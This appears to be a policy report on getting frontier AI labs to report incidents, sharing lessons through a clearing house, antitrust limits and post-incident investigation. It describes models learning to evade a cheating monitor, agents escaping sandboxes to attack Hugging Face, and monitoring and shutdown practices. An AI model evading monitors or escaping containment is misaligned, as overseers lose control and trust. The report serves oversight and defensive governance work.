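A single reward of $44.7m would be about three times the yearly budget of CAISI, the main US testing centre. It would still be good value in the invented example, where the report is worth $500m to others. Much of that benefit goes to competing labs, so a levy on them could fund the reward. If four competitors split it equally, each would pay about $11m. The levy would give them a reason to challenge worthless reports, but also to claim that a valuable report is worthless.

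Labs could easily exploit a fixed reward. Reporting a trivial finding might cost a lab only $3m in staff time, leaving it a profit of more than $41m. A lab could also split one fault into ten reports, or run a poorly contained test in the hope that something would escape. A careful lab with nothing to report would get no reward.

The payer could reduce these problems by waiting a year, then basing the payment on whether other labs had changed anything because of the report. It could refuse to pay for dangers a lab had knowingly created, and deduct any money the lab had saved by neglecting safety. But a lab would then know it would lose something by reporting without knowing whether it would be paid, so the reward might have to be larger. Paying mainly for reports of near misses and training faults is cheaper, and directs the money to warnings that can arrive before an accident.

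### Contracts, grants and insurance

Governments can reward labs with benefits other than cash. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), the law professor Yonathan Arbel proposes a charter for labs that lead on safety. Members would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance procedures and access to government data for safety research.

Priority for contracts is worth only a fraction of the profit at stake. If a contract would bring a lab $100m in profit and priority raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points, the priority is worth $10m. A contract that the government can cancel if the lab hides an incident has a much stronger effect. Suppose the lab already holds a contract with $150m of profit still to come. Being caught would then cost it $151m, and the left side of its condition becomes 5 + 0.3 × 151 = $50.3m, just enough to make reporting the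 more profitable choice. The threat of cancellation works like a fine, but the government can write it into a contract without a new law. It has no effect on a lab that sells nothing to the government, and officials may hesitate to cancel a service they depend on.

Research grants can pay labs to look for problems. In the earlier example, searching old records under a duty to report cost the lab an expected $9m plus staff time, because the search might turn up an expensive finding. A grant that covered this amount would remove the reason not to search, provided the lab had to report the results. It would also pay careful labs whose searches found nothing.

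Arbel prefers a tax credit for safety research. His model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which used a tax credit to encourage drug companies to work on rare diseases. Those companies already had money, and the credit changed how they spent it. He thinks AI labs have a similar problem, and notes that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team but gave the team only 1% to 2%. A tax credit could lead to better monitors, and so to more findings, but it would not make labs more willing to disclose them.

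Free computing power could attract smaller developers, but it would mean little to a company that can afford to train the largest models. Large labs may value government testing more, since testers with access to secret information can examine dangers that the labs' own staff cannot. A government could offer reporting labs earlier appointments with these testers. It should not let them skip tests as a reward, because a newly reported fault is a reason to keep testing.

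Insurers could charge lower premiums to labs that report. If a lab paid $20m a year for cover, a 10% discount would save it $2m, which might be enough to encourage near-miss reports but not costly ones. The discount would need to depend on the lab having a good reporting system, because raising the premium after each reported incident, as car insurers often do after an accident, would discourage reports. Refusing to cover damage from faults the lab had concealed would add much more pressure, since one large uninsured claim could exceed many years of discounts.

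### Paying in first

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that labs that agree to share reports each pay a deposit before joining. They would get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. The deposit addresses a lab's fear that it will expose its own failures while its competitors keep quiet about theirs. With money at stake for every lab, each has more reason to believe that the others will report.

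The proposal doesn't specify an amount, but the running example gives a rough size. If a lab forfeits its deposit when it is caught hiding a finding, the deposit adds to F. The lab then reports if 5 + 0.3 × (1 + deposit) exceeds $50m, which requires a deposit of more than $149m. With all four legal protections, about $36m is enough. Unlike a reward, the deposit costs the government almost nothing, and it doesn't have to be collected after a long court case, as a fine does.

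Repaying the deposit in stages weakens a lab's incentive to report. Once a lab has recovered half of a $149m deposit, that incentive is worth only about $28m, and the lab can safely hide the next expensive finding. The organisers could solve this by holding a fixed minimum until some years after the lab leaves. They would also need an independent judge of good faith, because a lab will dispute the loss of $149m and its competitors should not decide the matter. Labs that plan to hide findings have the most reason to refuse to pay into a voluntary scheme, so a government might make joining a condition of its contracts.

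The same proposal would give warnings only to labs that contribute their own. Suppose an accident would cost a lab $100m, and a warning reduces the risk from 30% to 6%, as in the five-lab example. That warning is worth $24m to the lab, so access to a few like it could justify the cost of taking part. But the rule would leave labs that don't contribute without warnings, and an accident at one of them could hurt everyone. Organisers could send urgent warnings to every lab and reserve the detailed analysis for contributors.

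### When regulation is politically blocked

Arbel argues for rewards partly because American politics leaves few alternatives. The federal government sees AI as a race with China, and industry groups resist even light rules. Tax credits and purchasing preferences don't slow companies down, so legislators can support them without voting to restrict American labs. He also expects rewards to prepare for later regulation. If enough labs adopt a practice to earn a reward, courts may come to treat it as the reasonable care every lab owes. Congress has not required labs to report, which supports his view of federal politics, although three states have passed laws.

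His main historical example is Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars. Volvo let competitors copy the design and became famous for safety. But a lab that reports an incident is admitting a failure, which is harder to advertise than an achievement like the seat belt. Rewards may therefore work for safety inventions but not for disclosure.

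Arbel also hopes to use prestige, such as a presidential medal for labs that publish their safety practices. He cites a US workplace safety programme whose members fly a special flag and have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. This is weak evidence that recognition prevents injuries because members must keep their injury rates low to receive the programme's benefits, as Toffel and Short mention. A medal for the year's most useful failure report could still help a careful lab explain to customers why it reports more incidents than its competitors.

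Arbel thinks labs would have little reason to abuse safety subsidies because the sums would be modest compared with what they already spend on making models more capable. But modest sums are also unlikely to persuade a lab to make an expensive disclosure. A government can withdraw a reward at the next budget, and a lab can decline it, unlike a legal duty. Credit for self-reporting can only reduce a penalty that already exists, so it is weaker still where regulation is blocked.

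These limits matter most for the worst findings, because none of these rewards comes close to the $1bn that a disclosure could cost a large lab's shareholders. Better detection could give labs a much stronger incentive to report. If the chance of discovery were 90%, a lab that stayed silent would probably suffer the $1bn loss anyway, so an extra penalty of about $106m for concealment would be enough to make reporting the cheaper choice.

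## Passing lessons between labs without spreading the danger

Penalties, protections and rewards can get labs to submit reports to a government office, but a report that stays there doesn't help other labs prevent the same problem. A clearing house collects reports, removes sensitive details and passes the lessons to others. NASA does this for American aviation. The leading US labs have only a voluntary channel, run by the Frontier Model Forum.

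### What a clearing house does

The first step is a single secure address where labs, employees and victims can send reports. Two reports that look minor on their own may describe the same fault, and only an office that receives both can notice the connection.

Staff then check the report by asking the lab for records and, where possible, reproducing the fault on another model. A lab can misjudge the cause of an incident, as Anthropic did at first with its July intrusions. But checking takes time, and a warning may arrive too late to help the labs that need it. In the earlier deposit example, a warning was worth $24m to a lab at risk. If following it up costs a lab $1m in staff time, even an unchecked warning is worth sending when it has more than a 1 in 24 chance (about 4%) of being right. The clearing house could send a short alert marked as unconfirmed and correct it later. It should save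 such alerts for urgent cases, because labs will stop reading them after following up several false alarms.

Before sending a fuller account, staff remove commercial secrets, which would help a competitor build a better product, and hazardous details, which would help someone cause harm.

They also decide how urgent the warning is. The most urgent reports concern faults that other labs probably have now and that could soon cause serious harm. On the day it learns that agents have found a way out of widely used sandbox software, the clearing house should contact the software's makers and every lab that uses it. A mistake that affects only slow, early-stage experiments can wait for a monthly bulletin.

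Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a document, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 10% with five recipients and 64% with fifty. It makes sense to send the details to a few people and the general lesson to many.

Finally, the clearing house asks each lab whether it looked for the fault, what it found and what it changed. Without these replies, nobody can tell whether a fault is rare or labs ignored the warning. If three out of four labs find the same fault, the cause is probably a practice they share rather than one team's carelessness.

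### One finding in three versions

Suppose a lab uses a monitor to flag cheating during training. Its alerts are meant only for staff, but a software update feeds them into the reward, so the model loses points whenever the monitor flags an attempt. The model learns to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Over three weeks, the share of attempts flagged falls from 4% to 0.5%, and staff think the model is improving. Then they check 1,000 attempts by hand and find cheating in 60 of them, or 6%.

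The lab reports all this, and the clearing house prepares three versions:

| Detail | For the agency | For rival labs | For the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Name and contact | "A developer" | "A developer" |
| Model | Abilities, computing power, planned release date | A large model in reinforcement learning | An AI model in training |
| Mistake | The faulty update and the affected runs | Monitor alerts reached the reward through a shared data field | Training rewarded the model for avoiding a monitor |
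| Effect | All figures, with access to transcripts | Alerts fell to 0.5%; hand checks found 6% | The model kept cheating while alerts fell |
| How it avoided the monitor | Full examples | General kinds of cheating that the monitor missed | Left out |
| How to check for the fault | The lab's own test results | Step-by-step test | Compare alerts with a hand-checked sample |

The agency gets the most information because it may have to judge whether the lab should stop using the model, and that depends on what the model can do. But it doesn't need a copy of the model's weights, and holding one would make it a target for thieves.

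The version for rival labs leaves out the computing power and the release date. These would reveal how far ahead the reporting lab is, which could make a race more dangerous, and they wouldn't help an engineer find the fault. The engineer does need the cause and the figures. A receiving lab might also want the full examples, to test whether its own monitor would miss them. The clearing house could run that test and return only the result, so the examples would stay in one place.

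The public version omits how the model avoided the monitor, partly because labs train new models on text from the internet. A public description of the method could accidentally teach a model about cheats, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did deliberately with invented documents. But staff can also remove too much. If the public version were only "A developer found a problem in training", it would reveal no secrets but be too vague to help anyone.

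Leaving out the lab's name gives only limited protection, because there are so few labs that a delayed product may show which one sent the report. The clearing house could hold non-urgent reports and publish several together, but urgent warnings can't wait for that.

### Who should receive what

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and colleagues propose a general rule for choosing recipients:

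| Information | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training methods, reward functions, computing power, planned uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Test results, incidents, near misses, dangerous abilities | Government, labs that contribute reports, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security, procedures that failed | Government, labs that contribute reports, independent experts |

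Government offices that receive reports would need good security, technical skill, the power to respond and independence from the labs. The reports need not all go to one office, since a cybersecurity agency may be the best recipient for some and a biosecurity agency for others. The independent experts would need to know a risky field well, especially one where the government lacks expertise.

The rule works well for an incident caused by a user but badly for the invented finding, because the fault there lies in how the lab calculated the reward, and only the government may see reward functions. Under the proposal, an incident report to other labs would not disclose training methods. If the clearing house applied this literally, rivals would learn that a model had hidden its cheating but not what to fix. The proposal concedes that the categories overlap, since alignment techniques, for example,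 are both a product feature and a safeguard. A better rule for training mistakes would let rivals see only the part of the method that failed.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines them:

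1. **Vulnerabilities.** Weaknesses that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
2. **Threats.** Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them.
3. **Capabilities of concern.** Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in weapons development, cyberattacks or "model autonomy".

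Members may use what they receive only for nine safety and security purposes, such as testing models, planning for incidents and improving safeguards. These limits should stop a lab from using a rival's report to improve its products, though a fix that makes a model more reliable improves both safety and the product.

Little is public about how members use the channel. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped Anthropic and OpenAI brief researchers at other firms about some of their publications, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In February 2026, its *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information about security flaws, along with collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum says these exchanges led to concrete improvements, but it has given no example that an outsider could check.

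It is unclear whether the agreement covers a model's own misbehaviour. A training fault that teaches a model to hide its cheating fits the words "weaknesses" and "intended functionality", but the examples in that category all involve an outsider attacking or tricking the model. "Model autonomy" refers to what a model can do, so it would not clearly include something a model has done. A lab could probably share such a finding under the agreement, but would not break the agreement by withholding it.

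The channel does not seem to have helped in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were both members, but there is no public sign that OpenAI used the Forum to pass on what its staff had noticed in May.

The Forum argues that labs should share near misses through voluntary channels and not in mandatory reports, but this would let labs choose whether to share the most useful warnings. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to a duty to report. That concern is sound, and a safe harbour for anything sent to the clearing house would address it.

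The Forum has planned since February to try sharing with other frontier AI companies. In June its director, Meserole (2026), still listed the same six members in testimony to Congress, so xAI and the Chinese labs were not members.

The exchange that the Linux Foundation proposed in August would be wider. More than 120 technology organisations back it, and its draft explicitly includes near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. It could also publish reusable tests and detection rules that other labs could act on. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says these are needed because there is often no software patch to issue when a model uses access it shouldn't have.

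### Which exchanges are legally risky

The main antitrust risk for labs that cooperate comes from Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts apply one of two tests. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output without asking whether the purpose was good. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

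Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* places safety exchanges along a similar scale. Combined with Felstead's analysis, it gives roughly this picture:

| Exchange between labs | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Signs of an attack, software flaws, defensive methods | Low |
| Technical reports of incidents and training faults | Low, if they leave out business plans |
| Abilities of unreleased models, release dates, spending on training | Substantial |
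| An agreement to delay or pause development | High; courts may treat it as a limit on output |
| An agreement on the price of safer models | Almost certainly illegal |

The version of the invented finding written for rival labs belongs in the second row. Adding the release date would move it down the table.

A lab that pauses on its own has made no agreement, and a lab that pauses because the law requires it does not violate antitrust law. Felstead also considers a scheme in which one auditor tests every lab's models and tells all the labs to pause if any model fails. Each lab would contract only with the auditor, but one lab's failure would still halt its rivals, so a court might treat the scheme as a joint limit on output.

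A clearing house can avoid this problem by describing the fault and a possible repair, then letting each lab decide what to do. It should also keep each lab's reply hidden from the others, because rivals who could read one another's promises to abandon a method might appear to have agreed to abandon it together.

The fear of lawsuits is realistic. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow development of the most capable models. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX backed him the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Nine days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the possible expense of paying subscribers. The suit concerns coordination on the pace of development, not the sharing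 of failures, but a cautious lawyer may advise a lab to avoid both.

### Guidance, review letters and an exemption

Official guidance is the easiest remedy for antitrust concerns about sharing. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise such concerns. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, said on 17 September that the government was considering updating that guidance to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He offered to meet any lab with a concern, and said none had asked.

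In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their broader guidance on working with competitors. In February 2026 they asked the public what should replace it (Justice Department, 2026). Comments closed in May, and *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article, found that no replacement had followed. Agencies can amend guidance quickly as technology changes, but it binds only the agencies that issue it. A court may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs and states can still sue labs that follow it.

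A business review letter gives a more specific answer. A company describes what it plans to do, and the Justice Department states whether it intends to object. The department relaunched these letters on 8 July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), applicants must hand over "all relevant data", which a lab under investigation may not want to do. The department can also withdraw a letter later, as it did in August with one it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). If the clearing house requested one letter for the whole arrangement, each lab would not have to hand over its files separately.

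Only Congress can create an antitrust exemption that also stops private lawsuits. An existing law on joint research gives partial protection, and the 2015 cybersecurity act has its own exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for AI companies. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that the proposal would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The invented finding would probably count as information about loss of control, since the model learned to evade its overseers.

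Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* cites a Bloomberg report that the bill had incorporated the Banks–Schiff proposal. Negotiators had not released a final text by early December, so it was unclear whether the proposal would become law.

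Most antitrust specialists who have commented think an exemption is unnecessary. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (a business lobby), asked a panel of experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Nearly all opposed a special law, and many wanted guidance. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no waiver. Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver", but for coordinating the pace of development, which carries far more legal risk than exchanging warnings. For a clearing house, updated guidance and one review letter would probably be enough to start. A narrow statute would still help if fear of private lawsuits kept labs from taking part.

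### Safety as a cover for collusion

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thinks they want barriers against new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

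Distrust of large companies is not the only reason for the suspicion. One of the Chamber's experts points out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. *The “Safety” Cartel* describes how this could happen with AI, because a lab that helps choose the safety threshold for a type of model also influences when a competitor's model may go on sale.

Labs have already used the Forum's channel for a purpose with large commercial stakes. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using it to detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of another company's model. There is a safety argument for stopping this, because the copies may lack safeguards, but US officials also estimate that unauthorised copying costs American labs billions of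 dollars in annual profit. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief at the time, when asked about the arrangement, said his team monitored such matters.

Reports of past mistakes would do little to help labs collude, because a cartel needs information about prices, output and plans. The clearing house can reduce the remaining risk of collusion by keeping labs out of its management and publishing its rules. It should also admit small developers. A rule that only contributors receive warnings could shut out a new company with few incidents to report, so a promise to report should count as its contribution.

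### The nuclear operators' example

The Frontier Model Forum names nuclear energy as an industry AI labs could learn from. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the flow of emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but the company did not do so in time. In March 1979 the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

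By the end of that year, the companies that ran US nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It studies events at each plant and sends the lessons to all the others. Its inspection teams include staff from other companies, so people who run one reactor regularly examine another. INPO gives its findings to the managers of the plant it inspected but not to the public, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with the rest.

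The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, reflects one reason the companies cooperated. They feared that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public against every reactor. They also had money at stake, because federal law makes all reactor owners share the bill if an accident's costs exceed one plant's insurance, and the industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's ratings into account.

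Peer pressure alone did not always work. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty, and the company then replaced its leaders.

AI labs, like nuclear plant operators, fear that one accident could damage the whole industry, but most of the other conditions that helped INPO work are missing. In 1979 most electricity companies were regional monopolies, so a company that admitted a fault did not lose customers to the companies it warned. Many also ran similar reactors from a few manufacturers, whereas labs build their own training systems and keep them secret. No US regulator can close an AI lab the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed Peach Bottom, and labs do not pay for one another's accidents. An AI version of INPO would need a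 regulator behind it, and probably shared insurance. It should also publish more than INPO does, because outside researchers have found faults in AI models that the labs missed.

### Sharing across borders

Government offices in Europe and the US may soon each hold reports that labs on the other side of the Atlantic need. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. The article refers to foreign "regulatory authorities", but the US testing centre CAISI is not a regulator, so an agreement would have to specify who in the US would receive the reports.

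Arnold and Llerena criticise some US state laws that restrict what officials may share, even within the country, from labs' assessments of their internal models. If an Illinois agency learned of a surprising advance in automated AI research, federal experts might never hear about it.

The government institutes that test AI are natural partners because they can understand a technical report and do not issue fines. They also make their own discoveries. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations. If two institutes used the same three-version format, one could send the other the version written for labs without revealing which company had reported.

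On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Countries would first agree on common categories and what to share, then work out how to share it securely. He wants the pilot to include near misses that governments and businesses encounter as users. Participation could remain voluntary, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*.

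Wong was speaking to leaders who had joined a September declaration calling for control of frontier AI. The United States and China, home to the leading labs, did not sign it, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Without them, a pilot would mostly collect problems that users notice and few that labs find in training.

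The two countries could still exchange a few things at low risk. The most urgent would be a notice that an AI agent had escaped and was attacking systems abroad. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese company instead, the Chinese government might have suspected an American state attack. A notice with the agents' network addresses would help the victim block them and might prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, to tell each other immediately about accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

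They could also exchange general descriptions of training mistakes and ways to check for them. They are unlikely to share test results on hacking or weapons, or details of weak safeguards, since either side could exploit them. Distrust is another obstacle. American labs use the Forum's channel to detect copying by Chinese companies, and the Banks–Schiff proposal treats those companies as a threat.

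Open publication needs no treaty. The developer of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, American labs and anyone else can read Apollo Research's findings about the model. For now, the public version of a warning is the one most likely to reach labs in both China and the United States, so it should include a way to check for the fault whenever publishing one is safe.

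## Using reports to correct and stop unsafe development

A report prevents the next accident only if somebody contains the danger, finds the cause and checks the repair before risky work resumes. Otherwise, a lab can warn every competitor about a fault and still repeat the accident itself. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July 2026 after rebuilding its package service, and by the next day agents had found a new way to reach the internet.

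### From the alarm to the restart

The first step is to decide how dangerous the event is and what has to stop at once. OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after the alarm of 27 June, but the company has since changed the default, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rule would probably have stopped the test two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the models it covers.

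Staff have to save the evidence before they repair anything. OpenAI's team cleared the message board during its rebuild, and a saved copy might have shown leaders that agents were co-operating.

The investigation has to examine the model's training as well as the flaw the agents used, because blocking one route out of a sandbox does little if training has taught the model to look for routes. The correction plan has to cover both. For the Hugging Face breach, a plan might have required the security team to give every test its own package service by a set date, then let specialists attack it for a week. The training team would have had to remove the tasks that rewarded probing for the grader and show that the behaviour became rarer in the next run.

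Someone other than the team that made the repair should run these tests. A named person then decides whether work may resume and records which risks remain.

### The federal key practices

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines control incidents and sets out ten voluntary practices for labs that train or test highly capable agents. The practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

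The first practice is to limit what agents can reach. Labs should give agents only the access their task needs, use infrastructure that serves a single test where possible, and restrict communication between agents to intended channels. OpenAI's package service broke the last two rules because tens of thousands of agents shared it. Under the second practice, lab staff should score the severity of incidents, rehearse their response, and assess the risks before a training run or test begins. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before work starts or resumes.

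Practices three and four concern detection. A lab should define each agent's boundaries and monitor its reasoning, actions and network traffic. It can also place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its limits. Labs should attack their own monitors to find weaknesses, and assume a model's output may contain an attack on the monitor reading it.

#### Evidence and shutdown

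The fifth practice is to collect and keep evidence. National Law Review lists what labs should preserve as far as an investigation needs it:

- the model's weights and earlier copies saved during training
- the environments in which the agents worked
- logs from the sandbox and the network
- actions and tool calls that the system rejected

Investigators can test the copies saved earlier in training to find out when the behaviour first appeared. Rejected actions show what an agent tried and failed to do, so they are often the only trace of a near miss. Under the guidance, people should also verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, because a model from the same family might share the fault under investigation.

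The sixth practice is to shut down the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones. The lab should then cancel any passwords or keys the agents obtained and remove whatever would let them return, such as hidden code or a secret communication channel.

#### Containment before resuming

The seventh practice, on restarting agents, would have mattered most on 7 July. Before a restart, a lab should rebuild its systems from copies it knows to be sound and repair or report the flaws the agents exploited. It should confirm that its monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work, and show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did. It should also write an after-action report and record the risk it has decided to accept.

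A replay tests only the route agents have already used. OpenAI's rebuilt service might have passed a replay and still failed to block the agents' new route. Labs therefore also need people who try to break the rebuilt system in new ways.

Incidents during training need extra care because a careless repair can teach the model to avoid the monitor. For example, penalising the model for each escape that a monitor catches can have this effect. The guidance uses the term "training-safe recovery" for choosing a repair that neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect later.

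#### Notification

The last three practices cover victims, the government and the public. Under the eighth, a lab should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including those that were not the final target. In the Hugging Face case, that would include the services whose accounts the agents used. The lab should also give the victims' security staff a timeline and transcripts so they don't have to reconstruct the attack from their own logs.

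Under the ninth practice, a lab makes any reports the law requires, then voluntarily tells the testing centre CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. These reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why. A list of the computers it broke into would help a victim, but other labs need to know why it broke in. The tenth practice is to tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

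A lab that ignores the guidance faces no direct penalty. National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, so a plaintiff might cite them against a lab that restarted too soon. But the guidance leaves the decision to resume with the lab's own leaders, who stand to lose from every day of delay.

### Who investigates

No outsider checked OpenAI's account of how training had shaped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research were more independent, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

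In September 2026, GovAI found that the investigations of that summer's incidents were voluntary and too narrow, and left important questions unanswered. OpenAI had notified the European authorities of the breach, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation or make labs routinely share what they learned. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules on which data labs must preserve. It also wants governments to make labs write plans to fix their failures, and to check that the labs carry out those plans.

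| Investigator | Main strength | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | Knows its systems and can start at once | Judges its own conduct | Near misses and incidents that stayed inside the lab |
| Independent organisation | Can publish unwelcome findings | Sees only what the lab agrees to show | Control incidents that reached outsiders |
| Government board | Can demand records and compare labs | Needs scarce experts and a new law | Deaths, large losses and cases where managers ignored warnings |

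The lab would still do much of the work in every case, since only its engineers know where the records are. The cases differ in who chooses the questions and who signs the conclusions.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a much stronger role for government. Before releasing a model, a lab would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The lab would need evidence for each claim in the case, such as the claim that the model can't help an attacker carry out a particular kind of cyberattack. Any event that weakens one of these claims would count as an incident, and the lab would have to report it within 24 hours of discovering it.

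A government agency would then help contain the danger if necessary and investigate the cause, with extensive access to the model and the lab's documents. It could order every relevant lab to improve its safety procedures, including labs not involved in the incident. Ortega bases this approach on US aviation, where one body investigates accidents and the regulator changes the rules for everyone.

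Ortega's proposal implies that a lab can restart after an incident when it has new evidence for the safety claim that the incident disproved. If an agent escapes containment during a test, for example, the lab would need new evidence that its agents can't reach the internet. But the proposal covers only publicly released models, while the worst incidents of 2026 happened in internal tests. A government would also need to ask for a safety case before training or internal use. An order to every lab should state the result labs must achieve and let them choose the method, because labs use different systems and a repair that works at one may do nothing at another.

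### Auditors inside labs

An investigator who arrives after an incident loses time negotiating access and learning how the lab works. One solution is to have auditors in the lab beforehand. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment and propose that outside evaluators get the same access as the lab's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. Regulators already place inspectors on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

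Under these recommendations, the evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The lab could remove sensitive information but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. The lab would then publish which recommendations it accepted and report on its progress. Evaluators would take serious or unresolved problems to the board, and to the government if the lab's governance failed to deal with them. Going to the board first suits a slow disagreement about safeguards, but it takes too long when AI agents are attacking someone, so evaluators should be able to call the government directly in an emergency.

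On-site evaluators will inevitably see trade secrets, and a lab may fear they will find evidence that could be used against it in court. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising the evaluators' activity, keeping them away from unrelated work and making them wait before they join a competitor.

Labs have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer said that managers had ignored an alarm and OpenAI did not confirm this,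 Apollo would need to find the alarm in the records before publishing the claim. Apollo could still disclose that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Anthropic gave six people from METR employee-level access in October. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who says that six people can't audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in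 an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton backed the letter. Government funding, or a levy on all the labs, would remove part of this conflict of interest.

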